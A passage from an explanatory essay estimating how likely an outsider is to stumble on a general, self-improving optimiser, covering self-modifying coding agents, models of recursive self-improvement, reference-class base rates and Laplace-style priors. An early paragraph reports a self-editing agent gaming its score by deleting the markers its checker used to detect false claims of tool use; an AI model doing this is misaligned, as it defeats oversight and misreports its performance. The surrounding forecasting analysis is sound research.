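Two more recent systems can change working software far more reliably than EURISKO could, because they use language models to propose changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions. In each round, the surrounding software picks an archived version, and that version examines its own failures and writes a modified copy of itself. If the copy still works, it joins the archive along with its score on a set of programming tasks.

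After 80 rounds, the best version of the agent could fix 50% of the real software bugs in one benchmark, up from 20%. On a second benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had gained better tools for editing files and had begun producing several solutions and choosing between them. But the underlying language model and the rules for managing the archive stayed fixed throughout, and better tools can improve an agent only so much without a better model.

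It also gamed its scoring, as EURISKO had. When the researchers scored versions on how rarely they falsely claimed to have run a tool, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking software used to detect false claims.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) improves programs for other purposes. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores the result. Language models then propose changes, and the system keeps the best programs to build on. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the method known since 1969 takes 49. It also made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so it helped speed up the creation of its own successor.

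But this speedup cut Gemini's total training time by only about 1%. If "23% faster" means the old time is 1.23 times the new one, the calculation originally took roughly 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could save no more than that. For the loop to continue, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding other parts to speed up, and people would have to keep writing tests for them.

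### The evidence in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the whole feedback loop at AI companies. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed the same. If doubling the efficiency of algorithms also doubles the rate at which people and AI find further improvements, efficiency keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. That percentage rises over time if the rate of finding improvements more than doubles, and falls if it less than doubles, though growth need not stop.

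They estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year;
- the effect of more efficient algorithms on AI capabilities, which they put at about 6.5;
- the effect of AI capabilities on research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

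The product has to exceed 1, so the last number has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to make research about 15% more productive.

To see how close companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

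4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required a roughly ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers gave between 1.4 and 2 times, and even a twofold gain comes to only about 4% per point. Anthropic, for its part, has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

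However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, it would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising, and cite OpenAI's report that internal coding's share of its research computing had grown a hundredfold in six months. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but they don't rule one out in the near future.

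They also expect temporary spurts. If training depends equally on two processes and AI can improve only one, cutting the resources that process needs to almost nothing would double overall efficiency. Progress would then stall until somebody improved the other process. The trader's goal of "run faster" could easily lead to a spurt of this kind, because his program might quickly remove all the wasteful steps in its code and then have no easy improvements left.

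### What a small firm could do with it

A lack of computing power limits how many new algorithms the trader can test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. It also limits how much the trader gains from better algorithms, because many improvements help only large systems. One estimate they cite is that algorithms for the main stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals computing power multiplied by either computing power or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of computing power, raising the quality from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and raising it further has no effect.

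The firm could spend its trading profits on more chips. That is also a feedback loop, but its speed is limited by how quickly the firm can make money in the markets and get chips delivered, and a person has to approve the orders.

On the fast view, none of this applies to the trader's discovery, because today's systems still have a fixed part that does most of the optimising. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky points out that evolution never redesigned natural selection as thoroughly as it redesigned animals, and that scientists have not rewritten the human brain. He expects a very different history once an optimiser can redesign everything that does the optimising. He accepts that a weak AI would achieve nothing this way, much as a chimpanzee couldn't usefully rewrite its own brain. He answers the objection that each step might take exponentially more work by arguing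 that human brains evolved under roughly constant selection without needing exponentially more time for each improvement. If he is right, and the last stretch takes close to the lower end of Byrnes's guess of 0 to 30 person-years, a few computers might be enough. But Yudkowsky himself says these analogies are good only for qualitative predictions.

The slow view fits the evidence from working systems better. By definition, a general optimiser is about as good as a skilled person in most fields. Even if designing optimisers is one of those fields, thousands of skilled people already do it, and they have not set off a runaway process. The trader's program would be equivalent to adding a few more, unless it ran much faster than a person or the firm could afford a great many copies. It would also have to judge its own changes, without someone like Lenat to check them each morning.

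Even if the program improved itself only slowly, the discovery would matter, because a company with far more computing power could buy or copy it, and *k* might rise above 1 with that extra computing power. But that would be a deliberate project by people who knew what the program was, and they would have many chances to notice how it was progressing.

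## Which past discoveries to compare it with

The calculation with invented figures gave each team doing narrow work one chance in a million per year of finding a general optimisation algorithm. A base rate would be better, but it needs a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to count. The trader is a person tuning a forecast, an outsider to AI research, an inventor who was looking for something else, and perhaps the solver of an open theoretical problem. Each description puts him in a different class, with a different rate of success.

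### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Anything has an indefinite number of properties, so it belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both figures can be true. If John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, his chance of benefiting is 10% when he is classed with Englishmen and 90% when he is classed with people who have consumption.

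Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised people to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. Records of consumptive Englishmen in Madeira would settle Smith's case. Without such records, the advice doesn't help, because neither of the remaining two classes is contained in the other.

For the trader, a suitably narrow class would be small firms that tune their own forecasting programs. No such firm is known to have found a general optimiser, but trading firms keep their methods secret, so there are no reliable statistics on what they have tried. To get a rate above zero, a forecaster has to widen the class by dropping some of these details, and the estimate depends on which ones they drop.

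It is tempting to think that only people who define probability as a frequency have this problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it arises for every interpretation of probability that gives any guidance:

- On the classical view, probability is the share of equally possible cases, and somebody has to decide how to divide up the cases.
- On the logical view, it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, which depends on which evidence goes in and how people describe it.
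- On the propensity view, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and somebody has to say which features of the set-up to hold fixed.
- On the subjective view, it is a degree of belief. If beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, no class is needed, but any number between 0 and 1 is then acceptable. If they also have to match known frequencies, the problem returns.

Hájek answers by treating conditional probabilities as basic, so that every probability is the probability of one thing given another. Smith then has a 10% chance given that he is English and a 90% chance given that he has consumption, and the two don't contradict each other. But he still has to choose which one to use when deciding whether to go to Madeira.

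*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for a prediction about one individual. An insurer with a million customers can check which ways of grouping them predicted best, but nobody can do that for the first accidental discovery of a general optimiser, because it is a single event.

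### An operating system or a flash of insight

In one forum discussion, two people disagreed about whether one person could build general AI, mainly because they compared it with different things. One compared it with an operating system and concluded that it needs a large team. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, personally wrote only about 2% of its kernel, the central part of the system, and a mind ought to be harder to build than a kernel. The other person expected something more like a mathematician's sudden insight and suspected that the missing idea would fit on a T-shirt, in which case one person may be enough.

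The Linux figure supports the first side less than it seems to, because it describes a kernel that other people have been adding to for years. Torvalds wrote the first working version largely alone in 1991, and the wheat story requires only a first working version. However, he was deliberately building an operating system and could follow the well-known design of Unix.

The believer in sudden insight's only reason was that several huge projects to build general AI had failed. The other person replied that such projects would also fail if general AI needed both a deep insight and a huge project, and the believer conceded that it might need both. Another problem is that huge projects fail in public, while a lone programmer who tries an idea and gives up usually leaves no record. Counting only the visible failures therefore makes large teams look worse than they are.

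### The comparison with start-ups

A later discussion was about a story in which a student in Wellington builds a general AI on a laptop. One participant found it fairly plausible that a single insight was still missing and that a lucky student might find it. Another accepted that an insight was missing but gave less than a 5% chance that somebody outside the biggest laboratories would find it first, and admitted to making up the number.

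A third participant objected that, if well-paid insiders always won, start-ups would not exist, everybody would still use Yahoo Search, and Lockheed Martin would have built the first commercially successful reusable rocket. The answer was that almost any good idea can make a start-up succeed, whereas general AI needs a very particular one. The objector replied that the difficulty of the idea was irrelevant, because they were discussing who would build general AI if somebody did.

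That reply is fair, but it means the start-up comparison can only give outsiders' share of the successes. To get outsiders' chance of success, you multiply that share by the chance that anybody succeeds. If the chance that anybody succeeds this year is 1% and outsiders' share is 5%, their chance is 1 in 2,000. Like the Wright brothers, the successful start-ups also succeeded at something they were trying to do. Google's founders were doctoral students in computer science working on web search, and SpaceX set out to build rockets.

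The same people also disagreed about how to count outsiders' efforts. One noted that small research groups seemed to have written most of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2019. Another answered that the usefulness of papers might vary by a factor of well over 100. Suppose small groups write 90 papers out of 100, and each of the other ten, from a big laboratory, is 100 times as likely to contain the missing insight. The small groups' share is then

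90 / (90 + 10 × 100) ≈ 8%

even though they write nine-tenths of the papers. Both numbers are invented.

### Large jumps in technology

Several groups of researchers have counted cases instead of arguing from one or two. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a study by AI Impacts, a project that studies past technology for clues about the future of AI. The researchers took 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building, and extrapolated each one. When a new record beat the trend, they calculated how many years of progress at the old rate the jump represented. They called a jump large if it represented at least a century of progress, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

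Ten events produced large, robust jumps. The nuclear bomb was the most dramatic. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

Grace gives the frequency of large, robust jumps in several ways:

- 32% of the trends had at least one;
- the average trend had 0.001 per year, or about a 10% chance of at least one in a century;
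- 1.4% of new data points were such jumps;
- they accounted for 14% of all progress.

Even after choosing a class of past discoveries, a forecaster has to choose whether to estimate the chance of discovery per year or per amount of progress. A fast trend may cover a century's worth of ordinary progress in a decade, and an estimate per year could then be much too low.

These rates are probably too high for an ordinary technology, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps. AI Impacts (2019) calls the set "heavily skewed" for this reason. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. Its author also tries assuming that only a third of those would count as large and robust, which lowers the figure to 8%, a quarter of Grace's.

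Large jumps are also more common in some kinds of trend than in others. In the updated tables from AI Impacts (2015), 11 of 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, had a large jump, but none of the six trends in how well products did their main job had one. A general optimiser would be a jump in how well software does its main job, though six trends are weak evidence that such jumps are rare. The study also included two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

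The main difficulty is that none of the ten events resembles the trader's find. People built the Great Eastern, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, because they wanted an enormous ship. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The closest case is the discovery of a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin. Physicists had thought their theory ruled this out above about 30 kelvin. The result was a great surprise, but experts found it while looking for better superconductors.

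One mechanism in the study does support the trader's case. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly far enough. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, in 1919, the record speed rose about fourfold at once. An optimiser might likewise improve gradually until it passed some threshold and became useful in many fields. However, Grace notes that the same thing happened with intercontinental missiles, and that anyone following rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted that jump.

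### Mathematical conjectures

If premise 1 is true, the missing optimiser is a bit like an unproved theorem, something that exists but nobody has yet found. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports how long conjectures stay open. In 2014, AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when it was resolved, if it had been. They updated the list in 2020. The researchers then used a standard method from medical statistics that includes unresolved conjectures, so one that has been open for 80 years counts as having lasted at least 80 years.

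The results closely fit a curve with a half-life of 117 years, which means that half the conjectures are still open after 117 years, a quarter after 234, and so on. The chance of a solution in any one year is therefore

1 − 2^(−1/117) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%, regardless of how long the problem has been open. That is about six times the yearly rate for large technological jumps.

Bergal lists several reasons to be cautious about the estimated half-life. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that have been solved, which would make the estimate too short. They may also pay more attention to especially hard ones, which would make it too long. The method can't show which effect is larger.

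Applying the rate to the trader raises other problems. A famous conjecture is a precise question that experts are trying to answer, whereas the trader isn't trying to answer any question about general intelligence. The 0.6% also includes disproofs, which correspond to discovering that no compact optimiser exists.

Most of the data also predate AI systems that can do research mathematics. Scientific American reports that a language model solved at least two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, each with an original proof and little human help. If the trader has similar tools, a rate based on past centuries may underestimate his chances, though specialists have the same tools.

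### Inventions found by chance

The best large source on accidental inventions is *The Value of European Patents* (Gambardella, Giuri and Mariani, 2005). It surveyed the inventors behind 9,017 patents in six European countries about how each invention came about.

| How the invention came about | Share of inventors |
|---|---|
| The intended result of a research project | 38.2% |
| An expected by-product of a project with another aim | 11.6% |
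| An unexpected by-product of a project with another aim | 11.6% |
| An idea from a job that wasn't inventing, which a research project then developed | 20.2% |
| Inspiration, or an idea from such a job, with no further research | 13.9% |
| Other | 4.6% |

Only the third row clearly describes people who aimed at one thing and found another, so its share, about 12%, is a better figure for unsought inventions than the popular claim of half. That claim comes from the survey's report, which says that the inventions outside the first two rows, about half the total, arose unexpectedly. ScienceAlert repeats a version in which half of all patents come from "happy accidents". But that half includes people who got an idea from a job that isn't inventing and still found what they were looking for, such as a factory engineer who keeps seeing a valve jam and designs a better one. The 12% is also rough,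 since it ranges from about 3% in France and Spain to nearly 17% in Germany and the Netherlands.

Accidental inventions also seem to be less important than planned ones on average. *From accidents to assets*, by Grimpe, Hoisl and colleagues, studied 8,530 patented inventions in 20 countries and found that the accidental ones were less likely to have a strong technological impact or to become products. A general optimiser would have an enormous impact, and the accidental share of discoveries that large is probably below 12%. But the paper also found that firms were more likely to earn money from accidental inventions by licensing them. This fits the wheat story fairly well, because delivery firms and chip designers would have more use for the program than a wheat trader.

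### Drugs found by chance

Medicine has many well-known lucky discoveries. Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson tried to count them in *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery* (2012). They searched three books and a paper for stories in which chance had helped, and matched these to a database of 1,437 drugs on the market. The stories matched 84 drugs, or 5.8%. Adding 263 chemical relatives of those drugs raised the share to 24.1%. For cancer drugs, the share including relatives was 35.2%.

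The 5.8% is the relevant figure here, because chemists often develop relatives of a successful drug on purpose. Of the 84 discoveries, 53 were made in the clinic, when a drug for one condition turned out to help with another. Dramamine, for instance, began as an antihistamine, and a trial participant noticed that it prevented travel sickness. The trader does something similar when he tries his wheat program on delivery routes.

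Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues counted a story only if someone both experienced a lucky event and understood its potential. Like Yaqub's collection, theirs therefore leaves out unrecognised finds. They acknowledge that four sources are few and suggest that the true share may be higher, because researchers sometimes leave luck out of their reports. One of the sources is a book called *Happy Accidents*, so they were not a random sample of the history of medicine.

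A drug also acts on a body that already works, and a fairly small molecule can have a large effect by blocking or triggering a single process. An optimiser has to do all the work itself, so useful drugs may be far more common among possible molecules than general optimisers are among possible programs.

### Breakthroughs by outsiders

Nobody knows how many outsiders have worked on fundamental problems without success, so the examples of Einstein and the Wright brothers can't show how often outsiders succeed. People who think an outsider could make the discovery often mention both. Einstein worked in a patent office when he published his theory of special relativity, but he also had a degree in physics and was trying to solve problems in physics.

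Patents provide some indirect data. In the European survey, 7.8% of the inventors were self-employed and 89.2% worked for an organisation they didn't own. But a self-employed engineer may be a leading specialist, and we can't infer the trader's knowledge of AI from his employment status. About a third of the patents had a single inventor, which is evidence that one person can often finish an invention, but doesn't show whether that person came from another field.

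A recent example from mathematics shows how hard it can be to classify someone as an outsider. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes Wouter van Doorn, the fourth most prolific commenter on a website about Erdős's open problems, who works for a company that provides customer service for other firms. He had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, and took six months off work to concentrate on it. He is an outsider in the sense that his job is in another field, but he has mathematical training and pursued the subject deliberately.

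The table sets out the classes side by side.

| Class | Source | Rate | Main reason it may not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, robust jumps in technology | Grace | 0.1% per trend per year | Deliberate projects, in trends chosen for likely jumps |
| Famous conjectures | Bergal | About 0.6% per conjecture per year | Experts aimed at a known question |
| Unsought patented inventions | Gambardella and colleagues | About 12% of inventions | Mostly modest inventions, and no failed projects |
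| Drugs found with the help of chance | Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues | 5.8% of drugs | Only finds that somebody recognised |
| Fundamental breakthroughs by outsiders | No count | Unknown | Famous names without the failures |

### The missing denominator

The patent and drug figures give the share of successful discoveries that were accidental, but we need the chance that someone working on something else makes a discovery by accident. Suppose a group of projects produces 100 inventions, 12 of them unexpected by-products. If there were 1,000 projects, the chance of an accidental invention was 1.2% per project. If there were a million, it was 0.0012%. The share of accidental inventions is 12% in both cases, so we can't tell from a list of successes which chance is correct.

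A bigger survey of patents would still leave out projects that never led to one. The survey described in *Inventors and invention processes in Europe* (Giuri, Mariani and colleagues, 2007) contacted the inventors of 27,531 patents and got replies for about a third. It deliberately included extra patents that other people had cited or opposed, since these tend to be more valuable. The researchers could correct for that because they knew how common such patents were, and the correction made little difference. They had no similar way to correct for the missing projects.

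Memory also distorts the comparison, because people tell stories about the accidents that turned out well. A history of medicine doesn't mention the chemist who spilled something and threw it away. Leaving out accidents that produced nothing makes the chance of success look too high, while leaving out valuable accidents that nobody recognised makes it look too low. Accidents that produced nothing are presumably far more common.

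### Averaging several classes

If no class fits well, a forecaster can use several and give each a weight. Tom Davidson, for example, drew on several classes in 2021 to estimate when general AI might arrive. Giving equal weight to the jumps and the conjectures produces a yearly chance of (0.1% + 0.6%) / 2, or 0.35%, that somebody finds a general optimiser. If 12% of such finds are unsought and 8% come from outsiders, the chance of the trader's kind of find is

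0.0035 × 0.12 × 0.08 ≈ 0.000034

or about 1 in 30,000 per year. The invented figures at the start gave 1 in 500 for a find, before allowing for self-improvement.

The new number is not much more reliable. The 8% is the share of inventors who are self-employed, a group that probably excludes most of a trading firm's staff. The multiplication also assumes that the proportion of discoveries that were unsought is the same for outsiders as for everyone else, and there are no data on that. The two yearly rates describe things people were mostly trying to achieve.

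The method of averaging can matter even more than the weights. Suppose we add a third class, based on random search through programs, with a chance of one in a trillion per year. The ordinary average of the three rates is about 1 in 430. The geometric average, which is the cube root of their product, is about 1 in 550,000. If the weights represent how likely each class is to be the right comparison, the ordinary average is the correct one. It depends mostly on the class with the highest rate, so a sceptic who wants a tiny probability has to show that the favourable classes deserve almost no weight, and adding classes in which success is nearly impossible isn't enough.

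### Naming the method

People often call this kind of estimate the "outside view", as opposed to an "inside view" based on how the thing itself works. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, argues that people should stop using the term "outside view" because it has come to cover so many methods. He recommends naming the method instead, such as reference class forecasting, trend extrapolation, analogy or intuition. He uses "reference class forecasting" to mean computing a probability from how often similar events happened in similar situations.

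Bergal's figure for conjectures can support a reference class forecast because it comes from a count of cases. The comparisons with Linux and Einstein are analogies, each with a single case. Saying that "the outside view" favours large teams only because Linux had one treats one example as if it were a statistic.

One critic of the post objected that breaking a concept into its parts is meant to help people think about it, and that a permanent ban goes too far. Another participant argued that even fairly bad reference classes are more reliable than the best inside view people can realistically manage. Kokotajlo's advice doesn't settle that dispute or tell a forecaster which class to choose, though it does make the choice harder to hide.

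### Events without precedent

Some people think an unprecedented event has no reference class. Kokotajlo's post opens with an exchange in which one person says that nobody has ever seen general AI take off, so any attempt to understand it has to use the outside view. The other calls this "exactly backwards", because past cases would be much more useful if there had been many takeoffs.

The second person is right that a reference class works better when it contains close matches. But every event, including next Tuesday's wheat price, is unprecedented if we describe it in enough detail, and people still make sensible forecasts. If a lack of close matches rules out calling the accident improbable, it also rules out calling it likely.

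The nuclear bomb shows how historical comparisons can mislead. In 1940, a forecaster who relied on a thousand years of explosives would have expected the next one to be slightly more powerful than the last. Physicists who understood fission had good reason to expect something far more powerful. There is no comparable theory for predicting when a small program is about to become a general optimiser, so historical comparisons deserve more weight here than they did in 1940.

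A forecaster can also use a different class for each premise. The patent survey is relevant to premise 2 because it concerns people who find things they weren't looking for. The study of technological jumps is more relevant to whether progress would be sudden. None of the classes provides much evidence about premise 1.

The people most like the trader are others who tune search and forecasting programs for practical purposes. In principle, one could estimate how many there have been and how long they have worked, which would supply the denominator missing from the comparisons with patents and drugs. However, none of them is known to have found a general optimisation algorithm.

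## Estimating a rate when there have been no successes

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to divide the number of successes by the number of attempts. None of the people who tune search and forecasting programs has found a general optimisation algorithm by accident, so this method gives a rate of zero, however many of them there have been. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the method is flawed because it gives zero probability to anything that hasn't happened yet. On the morning of the Wright brothers' first flight, it would have put the chance of powered flight that day at zero.

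### The rule of three

Surgeons have the same problem when an operation has gone well every time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a formula that they credit to Hanley. If none of *n* patients has had a complication, and *n* is more than 30, the rate of that complication is probably no higher than 3/*n*. After 300 operations without a death, for example, the death rate is probably no higher than 1%.

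The 3 comes from counting a clean record as surprising when its chance is below 5%. If each patient has a chance *p* of the complication, the chance that all *n* escape it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 patients and a 1% rate, the chance of a clean record is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and any higher rate makes a clean record less likely.

People usually date the start of AI research to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By 2020 the field had gone 64 years without producing general AI, so the rule gives an upper limit of 3/64, or about 4.7% a year. This is a limit, not a best guess. Using it as a best guess would put the chance of general AI between 2020 and 2036 at 54%.

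Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that nobody had in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make these look more common than they are. For instance, a side effect that none of 100 patients had gets an upper limit of 3%, while one that 10 of 1,000 patients had gets an estimate of 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the overestimate grows when people combine several such limits. The accident argument multiplies several probabilities, so using an upper limit for each would make the result much too high.

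So a forecaster needs a best estimate as well as an upper limit, and to get one she has to state what she believed before seeing the failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" about those beliefs, and to use all the available information.

### Laplace's rule

In the 18th century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for somebody who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. For an event that has failed to happen in *n* trials, the same assumptions give the next trial a chance of

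1 / (*n* + 2)

The same answer comes from adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then dividing successes by attempts. Forecasters call the two additions the *virtual* success and failure.

To look further ahead, we multiply the chances that each later trial fails. For *m* more trials this is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

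Nearly everything cancels, leaving (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

With 64 failed years and 16 to go, that is 16/81, or about 20%.

### Davidson's correction

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), starts from this 20% and argues that it is too high. Davidson was forecasting general AI, which he defined as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. That includes huge systems that large companies build on purpose, so his forecast isn't about the trader, but his method can be adapted.

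His main objection is that Laplace's rule gives the first trial (*n* = 0) a 1/2 chance of success. Somebody using the rule in 1956 would have been 50% confident of general AI within a year, and 91% confident within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The 64 failures lower the estimate a great deal, but they don't fully correct for such an optimistic start.

Choosing another standard prior doesn't solve the problem. The Jeffreys prior, which amounts to half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, also gives the first year a 50% chance. Its figure for 2036 is about 11%, roughly half of Laplace's, although both priors are meant to assume almost nothing.

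Davidson replaced Laplace's rule with a family of rules that have four inputs:

- the *start date*, before which failures tell us very little, usually 1956;
- the *trial*, such as a calendar year;
- the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success given to the first trial;
- the *number of virtual successes*, which sets how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*X* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the next trial has a chance of

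1 / (*X* + *n*/*v*)

Suppose somebody starts with an estimate of 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. With one virtual success, her estimate drops to 1/200. With ten, it drops only to 1/110, which would make sense if she had been very sure of the original figure. With a tenth of a virtual success, it drops to 1/1,100. Davidson thought both extremes unreasonable for general AI and preferred to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

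His central first-trial probability was 1/300. With one virtual success, the chance for 2021 after 64 failures is 1/364, for 2022 it is 1/365, and so on. The chance that all 16 years to 2036 fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

so the chance of success is 16/379, or about 4%. Without the 64 failures it would have been 16/315, about 5%. Someone who already expected the work to take centuries learns little from its first 64 years.

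### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability, and thought all of the resulting arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | Most |
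| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The 11 successes he listed for the first class took a median of 75 years. His cautious figure of 1/300 allows for the failed fields that this list leaves out. The second class is a check against absurd results. If the method gave every ambitious project a high chance of success, it would predict several transformative inventions a decade, more than actually occur. The conjectures have the best data, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building general AI.

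He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. This choice matters more than the other inputs, as the table of results for 2036 shows.

| First-trial probability | Chance of general AI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% |

By contrast, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Davidson also tried starting in 5000 BC, reasoning that people have always wanted to automate their work. Counting every year equally gives 0.2%. But he thought ancient years should count for much less because technology advanced so slowly then. When years are weighted by technological progress, the period up to 1956 counts as only 139 modern years, and the estimate is 3.1%.

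General AI may also need several separate breakthroughs, as Hanson would expect. Davidson modelled this by requiring a number of independent parts, while keeping the chance of finishing within the first century fixed. Requiring two parts raises the 4.2% estimate to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The estimate rises because requiring many parts mainly rules out success in the first few decades, which moves probability into later ones. It falls instead if we know that several parts are still missing. If three independent parts have each resisted 64 years of work, Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of being completed by 2036, so the chance of completing all three by then is 0.8%.

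### The results, and how they have aged

A calendar year counts as one trial however much research people do in it, so Davidson also used two other definitions. He defined a trial first as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, and then as a 1% increase in the computing used to train the largest system. Both quantities were growing fast, so both definitions gave more trials by 2036. His central estimates were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing.

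He then combined all three and gave a 10% initial weight to the possibility that nobody can build general AI. The central result was an 8% chance of general AI by 2036. Cautious choices throughout gave 1%, and aggressive ones gave 18%.

These forecasts use data up to 2020, and some of the inputs are now badly out of date. The largest training run Davidson knew of was GPT-3's, at about 3 × 10^23 operations. GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as many. That is equivalent to about 420 successive increases of 1%, more than half of the roughly 770 in his cautious forecast for the whole period to 2036.

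Davidson also calculated that his central 8% should fall to 4.6% if nobody had built general AI by the end of 2025. He deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can do. He wanted to know what somebody should believe if she had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that it hadn't yet succeeded. He acknowledged that such an estimate isn't useful when better evidence is available, and gave the example of an iPhone whose release date Apple has already announced. In 2026, the abilities of existing systems are much better evidence about general AI than a count of years. There is no comparable measure of progress towards an accidental find by an outsider, so the method is more useful for the trader than for the question Davidson designed it for.

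### Objections to the method

One reader of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a forum post introducing the work, objected that the Dartmouth researchers had been "gloriously optimistic", so a high chance of success in the first year might not have seemed absurd in 1956. Davidson accepted this as a reason to raise the first-trial probability somewhat, though not to 50%.

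The same reader suspected Davidson of counting the failures twice. Davidson had chosen a low first-trial probability because general AI is a highly ambitious goal, but perhaps people only know how ambitious it is because 65 years of work haven't achieved it. Davidson answered that people could fairly have called the goal highly ambitious in 1956, since general AI would automate almost all labour. He conceded that knowing about the failures might still have made his range too low. Anyone who now estimates how likely an accidental find seemed before the search began runs the same risk.

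A higher first-trial probability can lead to a lower forecast if the forecaster allows that success may be impossible. Suppose she starts with a 20% probability that it is impossible and, if it is possible, gives the first year a 1/100 chance of success. After 64 failures, her probability that success is impossible rises to 29%, and her estimate of the chance of success by 2036 is 6.3%. If she gives the first year a 1/10 chance instead, the same failures are much stronger evidence that success is impossible. Her probability of that rises to 67%, and her estimate for 2036 is slightly lower, at 5.9%.

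### What counts as a trial

Treating 1956 as the first trial assumes that each trial lasts a year, but nothing about AI makes a year the natural unit. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however long it lasts. Under this rule, the chance of general AI within ten years of Dartmouth is 83% if a trial lasts two years, 91% if it lasts one year, and 99% if it lasts a month.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate the problem with two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. Ada treats the decade as one failed trial, so she puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. Byron treats it as ten failed trials and gets 10/21, or about 48%. They reach different answers from the same data because, before looking at any records, Ada thought a decade without an earthquake had a chance of 1/2, and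 Byron thought it had a chance of 1/11.

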